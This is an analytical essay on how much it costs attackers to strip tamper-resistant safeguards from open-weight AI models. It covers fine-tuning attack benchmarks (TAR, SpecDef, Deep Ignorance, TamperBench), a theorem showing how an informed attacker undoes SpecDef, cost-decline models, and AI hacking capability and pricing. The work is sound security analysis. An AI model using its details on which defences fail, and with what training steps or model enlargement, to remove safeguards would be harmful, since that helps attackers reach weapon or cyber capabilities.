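| RMU, which trains a model to forget a subject | 25.9% | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, stronger filter | 40.8% | Not reached in 510 | 126 |
| SpecDef | 20.4% | Training failed | Training failed |

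The step counts are averages over three runs. The models had about 8 billion parameters, except for O'Brien and colleagues' separately trained Deep Ignorance model, which had 6.9 billion. SpecDef's starting score is low because another method had suppressed the knowledge before the researchers applied SpecDef.

The results depend heavily on the learning rate, which the attacker can choose. TAR looked very strong at the lowest rate tested, where the model's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At the highest rate, TAR delayed the attacker by 56 steps. Only SpecDef prevented a successful attack at every learning rate tested.

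### Why 126 steps and not 10,000

The Deep Ignorance model resisted fine-tuning for 126 steps in this comparison, although its developers had reported resistance for 10,000. The most important difference is probably the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers, in which the relevant facts are mixed with much else, while Rosati and colleagues used questions from the benchmark itself. At six questions per step, 126 steps is only about 750 questions.

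Training on such questions can improve a score without restoring much knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Three language models all picked the correct answer to nearly a third of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore measured resistance on harder subsets, while the 2026 comparison used the full benchmark. Their unfiltered model, trained on all the biology, scored only 52.8% on the full benchmark. A filtered model that scores above 60% after training on 750 questions has probably learned something about the test, whether or not it also learned the missing biology.

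General practice at multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the gap, however. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects, its score on the harder biology questions rose by only about two percentage points. Any advantage must come from something more specific to WMDP's biology questions. It could be patterns in how the questions were written or real facts that recur across them, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

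The learning rate may also explain some of the difference. In the 2026 comparison, the filtered model did not reach the target within 510 steps when trained at a third of the highest rate. The 10,000-step attack used a rate between that one and the highest.

Neither experiment measured whether a model could help anyone make a weapon. The 10,000-step result shows that it is hard to teach a filtered model a subject from a general collection of papers. The 126-step result suggests that training can take far fewer steps when the material closely matches what the attacker wants. Unlike the price of a password guess, neither result should be treated as the general cost of an attack.

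### What an informed attacker can undo

SpecDef did best in the comparison, but Rosati and colleagues also proved that it cannot stop an attacker who understands it. By their theorem, an attacker willing to train a model *k* times larger can reduce the largest singular value across the model's weight matrices from *M* to *M*<sup>1/*k*</sup> while keeping the model's behaviour the same.

If *M* is a million, an attacker can reduce it to 1,000 by using a model twice as large, or to 10 by using one six times as large. If the defender raises *M* to a billion, the attacker needs a model nine times as large to reduce it to 10. Each thousandfold increase in *M* therefore adds the same fixed amount to the compute the attacker needs, whereas with key stretching it would multiply that compute by a thousand.

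The researchers measured this overhead on a small model after applying SpecDef to all its layers. To restore normal training, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger at an α of 100,000, six times larger at a million, and ten times larger at ten million. At the strongest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase would be a bigger obstacle for a model that already fills an attacker's hardware, but anyone who can rent more processors could overcome it.

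The theorem covers defences that slow training by increasing curvature. It assumes that the network's inputs have a limited size, and that parts other than the weight matrices, such as the simple functions between layers, cannot amplify signals without limit. Under these assumptions, a defender can increase curvature indefinitely only in the weight matrices, where an attacker can always undo the increase. The result extends to common types of model under further technical conditions.

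They also claim more broadly that the same limit applies to any defence that works by maximising the number of training steps an attacker needs. This depends partly on their argument that distance and sticking points offer little protection, which is reasonable but not part of the proof. Data filtering may be an exception, because a model can't learn a fact that is missing from both its weights and the attacker's data, however fast it trains. Filtering offers less protection if the attacker has good data, as the 126-step result suggests.

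### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish between *safety*, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and *security*, where someone is. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might weaken the safeguards unintentionally. A barrier that an expert could remove still helps here, because the company isn't trying to get around it. Among deliberate attackers, the researchers expect such barriers to deter only those with little skill or money, not a state that wants help with weapons.

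Even for preventing accidents, SpecDef has a serious drawback. It blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition. The company in this example could not accidentally weaken the safeguards, but it also could not adapt the model to its documents. It would have a good reason to undo the defence or choose another model, which is the pressure the 2024 paper warned about. SpecDef is better suited to a model that people only need to run. The researchers hope later versions could block training on only particular kinds of data.

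### Testing many defences in the same way

Published results are hard to compare because each team tends to test its own defence with its own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. They tried 40 configurations of each of nine attacks on every model. They then scored the attacked model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly it complied. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability.

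At least one attack worked well on every model, producing a harm score above 0.74. The undefended Llama model's highest harm score was 0.88. Of the defences, TAR lowered the highest score the most, by 0.12. However, before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on the test of general ability, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The TAR model therefore fails the stability condition. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's general ability but lowered the highest harm score by only 0.01.

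Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability and still let most of the harmful behaviour return.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful. This attack is more like fine-tuning on a customer's dataset that contains a little harmful text than a deliberate attempt to remove a model's safeguards. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, the harm score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. This result fits the distinction between safety and security. Unlike SpecDef, Booster does not work by making all training fail.

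TamperBench tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so its results do not apply to data filtering, which removes knowledge. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, but in a smaller trial, 32-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models were about as easy to tamper with.

All these measurements assume that the attacker has to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning fail against kinds of tampering that need less compute and involve no training.

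## Which attackers a cost deters, and for how long

A safeguard that costs $200 to remove might discourage a curious student, but it would not discourage an intelligence agency. A count of training steps or search hours therefore means little until someone specifies the attacker. The case for deterring attackers with imposed costs rests on four assumptions:

- The attacker has a limited budget.
- They compare the cost of an attack with the likely gain, and give up if it isn't worthwhile.
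- They have no cheaper way to get the same capability.
- The cost stays high for as long as the capability is dangerous.

All four are roughly true of someone cracking stolen passwords for profit, but each is doubtful for at least some of the people who might misuse an AI model.

### Attackers who don't want profit

A profit-seeking attacker, like the password thief in Blocki and colleagues' model, stops when an attempt costs more than it is likely to earn. A stolen password is worth a few dollars, so a small cost can be enough to deter the thief. A ransomware gang that hopes to get millions of dollars from one victim would tolerate a much larger cost. A government that wants to disable a rival's power grid, or a terrorist group that wants to kill as many people as possible, may not value success in money.

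Costs can still limit such attackers by using up their money. Suppose a group has $1 million and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. At $1,000 per attempt, it can try 1,000 times and will almost certainly succeed. At $10,000, it can try 100 times and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At $100,000, it can try ten times, and the chance is about 10%.

That result would be poor protection for a weapon that one successful attacker could use to kill thousands of people, though it would be good for a password system, where losing a tenth of the accounts is bad but tolerable.

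The cost of getting past a safeguard may also be small compared with the rest of the attacker's project. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to pay for a laboratory, materials and months of work. If those cost $500,000, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to remove adds 2%. Anyone who couldn't afford the $10,000 probably couldn't afford the laboratory either, so the safeguard would stop few people who would otherwise have succeeded. The same cost could matter more in a cyberattack, where the attacker may need little besides software.

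Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected a similar division among hackers up to 2027. It predicted that only highly capable states with enough money, good training data and expertise would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. These other groups have less to spend, so costs should deter them more easily, but they can also switch to a model with weaker protection.

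### Which budget to design for

Researchers disagree about how large an attack a tamper-resistant model should withstand. In some of Rosati and colleagues' early experiments, the attacker trained the model with one pass through 10,000 examples. Critics consider this a tiny attack. They argue that if the likely attackers are hobbyists who want to remove the safeguards from open-weight models, defenders should assume a budget of at least $1 million and perhaps much more. For a country such as China or a large terrorist group, the critics say defenders should assume a budget of 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model.

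For a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, that range is $780,000 to $7.8 million. For one that cost $1 billion, it is $10 million to $100 million. The defences in published tests have mostly failed against attacks costing a few hundred dollars or less.

Once someone has removed a model's safeguards, attackers can share the model. The relevant budget is therefore what the most determined person or group willing to share it would spend, not what a typical user would. Even a cost of $1 million may not deter hobbyists, because a thousand of them could contribute $1,000 each.

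Supporters of this research accept that the early attacks were small and that no such defence can stop a group able to train its own model, but they see value in stopping everyone with less money. They add that if governments could detect large training runs, and removing a defence cost nearly as much as training the model, even rich attackers would have no cheap way to avoid detection.

That reply depends on dangerous capabilities continuing to require a lot of computation. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open-weight language models and found that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated the computation needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures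 needed more computation than these campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop them would also block many legitimate users.

### The ceiling on removal cost

An attacker who wants a capability can choose the cheapest way to get it. Let *R* be the cost of removing a model's safeguards, *T* the cost of training an equivalent model, *D* the cost of distilling one and *S* the cost of switching to an unprotected model that is good enough. The attacker pays

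min(*R*, *T*, *D*, *S*).

A developer can raise only *R*, and raising it has no further effect once it exceeds the lowest of the other costs. If an equivalent model would cost $10 million to train, a safeguard that costs $50 million to remove protects no better than one that costs $10 million to remove.

In practice, *R* may stay well below the cost of training, because most of a model's original training covers subjects unrelated to the intended misuse. An attacker who starts with a model already trained on language and general science has to add or restore only what is missing.

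Distillation can also take much less computation than the original training. Anson Ho gives an old example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from the research organisation Epoch AI. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took 3% as much computation to train. At that ratio, copying a model that cost $100 million to train would take $3 million of computation, plus the cost of the queries.

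A distilled copy may lack the original model's most advanced skills. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. It is far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

Switching to another model is often an attacker's cheapest option, because downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing. Even if nine developers adopt an excellent safeguard, attackers can use an equally capable model that a tenth releases without it.

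### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of a safeguard on a hosted model therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months. Several organisations measured the gap again in 2026. AISI published its own comparison of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both general and hacking ability.

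| Evaluator | Date | Models and abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The results vary partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. AISI found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short exercises but nearly seven on a long simulated attack.

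Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, up from 11 for GLM-5.2, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that its earlier results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would do the same.

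Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Safeguards on open models do little to prevent such use. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing, and CAISI (2026) notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

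Restricting a hosted model protects a given level of hacking ability for roughly half a year, perhaps longer after a sudden jump in ability. AISI tested only hacking and cautioned against applying its results to other abilities, such as biology.

### Keeping a barrier above $10,000 for three years

The cost of removing a safeguard also falls over time. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a safeguard that must still cost at least $10,000 to remove in three years has to cost at least $10,000 × *r*<sup>3</sup> to remove today. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which would cost an attacker about $100 to $200 in rented compute.

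A common estimate is that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing performance and better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three. Together, these reduce costs by a factor of *r* = 4.2 a year, or about 74 over three years. For removal to still cost $10,000 after three years, it would have to cost roughly $740,000 today. If only hardware improved, costs would fall by a factor of about 2.7 over the same period, and removal would have to cost about $27,000 today.

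Newer estimates of both rates are higher. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Ho's personal best guess was that software improvements, meaning better algorithms and training data, reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% interval of two to 50.

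| Assumption | Yearly factor | Three-year factor | Removal cost needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, older rate | 1.4 | 2.7 | $27,000 |
| Hardware only, newer rate | 1.49 | 3.3 | $33,000 |
| Older hardware rate, software at 3 | 4.2 | 74 | $740,000 |
| Newer hardware rate, software at 2 | 2.98 | 26 | $265,000 |
| Newer hardware rate, software at 10 | 14.9 | 3,300 | $33 million |
| Newer hardware rate, software at 50 | 74.5 | 413,000 | $4.1 billion |

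The software rate makes by far the largest difference, and it is the least certain number. Ho found published estimates for the early stage of training ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Developers seldom reveal how much computation they used, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated a factor of about 60 by looking only at the model that used the least training computation to reach each level of ability. A commenter on the analysis thought 60 was too high but three was too low.

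An attacker with little money may also benefit less than these averages, because some improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison Ho cites, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

### Removal and retraining get cheaper at different rates

The software rate measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to train a new model of a given ability, which lowers the ceiling. It doesn't directly measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to remove safeguards from a released model. Better chips reduce the cost of removal. Better attack methods and data do too, but there appears to be no published estimate of their yearly effect. The hardware-only rows therefore give a minimum for how fast the removal cost falls, while the combined rows describe the ceiling.

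The difference matters because the ceiling can fall below the cost of removal. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and its safeguards cost $1 million to remove. If better hardware lowers both costs, but software improving tenfold a year lowers only the training cost, both will be about $670,000 after one year. After three years, removing the safeguards will cost about $300,000 and training an equivalent model about $3,000, so attackers will have no reason to remove them.

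A larger model might keep its protection for longer. If removal costs *C*<sub>0</sub> for a model with *N*<sub>0</sub> parameters, a simple assumption is that for one with *N* parameters it costs

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> × (*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If an attack takes the same number of steps whatever the model's size, *k* is about 1, because the computation per step is proportional to size. Removal that costs $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters would then cost $20,000 for one with 700 billion, falling to about $6,000 after three years of better hardware. For the cost to still be above $10,000 after those three years, *k* would have to be about 1.1, or about 2.2 for a model with only 70 billion parameters.

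Nobody seems to have measured *k* well. It could be below 1, because larger models usually learn from fewer examples and may be better at inferring missing knowledge from related subjects. In a small trial by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones, which doesn't suggest a high *k*. However, the trial tested refusals, not missing knowledge.

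A password system can avoid most of this problem by raising its settings as hardware improves. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better-protected version, but anyone who has the old weights can keep using them. A published model is thus like a stolen password file, and the developer has to choose a cost at release that will stay high enough for the model's whole useful life.

### Paying for skill

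Attackers have traditionally needed skill as well as money, and skill is harder to get. AI models are making it easier to get, at least in hacking. In 2023, the best models could manage tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. Before April 2025, none could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI.

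Models also do better when their users spend more. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than cyber tests usually allow. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

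Each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which limits what a defender can achieve by making computation more expensive. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If a provider doubled its prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could buy half as many tokens, and the success rate would fall by only about 5 points. A tenfold price increase would lower it by about 18 points.

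AISI estimates that its 32-step attack on a simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours, or $2,000 of work at $100 an hour. A 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper models don't get as far as the best ones. Four publicly available closed models have completed all 32 steps, and the most capable did so in six or seven of ten attempts. The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because no staff try to stop the intruder and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network.

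Two tests on web browsers measured the cost of turning a known flaw into a working attack. In early 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6. Two succeeded, but only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The tests are too different to show how fast the price is falling, but even the weakest class of attacker that RAND defines could afford $1,000.

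These prices will probably keep falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, an $85 attempt would cost $8.50 to $17 a year later.

Money doesn't yet replace all of the skill. Specialists set up the models in all of these tests, and a novice with the same budget might not know what to ask for or how to recognise a wrong answer. But the shift from skill to money also affects safeguards, which are hard to remove partly because fine-tuning a model takes some engineering knowledge. As AI agents learn to do that engineering, the attacker's remaining costs will increasingly be computation and data.

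### What modest costs can do

A modest cost can stop casual misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for help in a moment of anger or curiosity may give up after a refusal, and is unlikely to rent processors and assemble training data. The cost works best as a deterrent on a hosted model, where each new user faces the same obstacle. With open weights, it works only until someone shares an altered copy that is easy to find and run.

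A modest cost can also delay more serious attackers. If removing a safeguard costs *C* today, the attacker has a budget of *B* and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the safeguard will be beyond the attacker's budget for

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r* years.

If removing a safeguard costs $100,000, an attacker with $10,000 has to wait until the cost falls tenfold. If the cost falls only as fast as hardware improves, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the delay is 5.8 years. At a factor of 4.2 a year it is 1.6 years, and at 14.9 it is about ten months. Making the safeguard ten times more expensive to remove would only double the delay. The delay ends early if an unprotected model of similar ability appears first.

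The delay's usefulness depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. For example, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla used a model unavailable to the public to help make its browser more secure. Mozilla reported a dramatic change within a few months, which it attributed to more capable models and to its own better methods of directing them and filtering their results.

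Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 could work out an attack from the fix itself, which suggests that this precaution is no longer enough. Defenders who use their extra time to find flaws may therefore give attackers new opportunities if they take weeks to deliver the fixes.

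Some defenders also need far more time than others to prepare. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Six months may be enough for a browser maker to fix most of the flaws it finds and deliver the updates, but it is much less useful to a hospital with equipment it can't easily update, or to a government that needs years to build up vaccine production.
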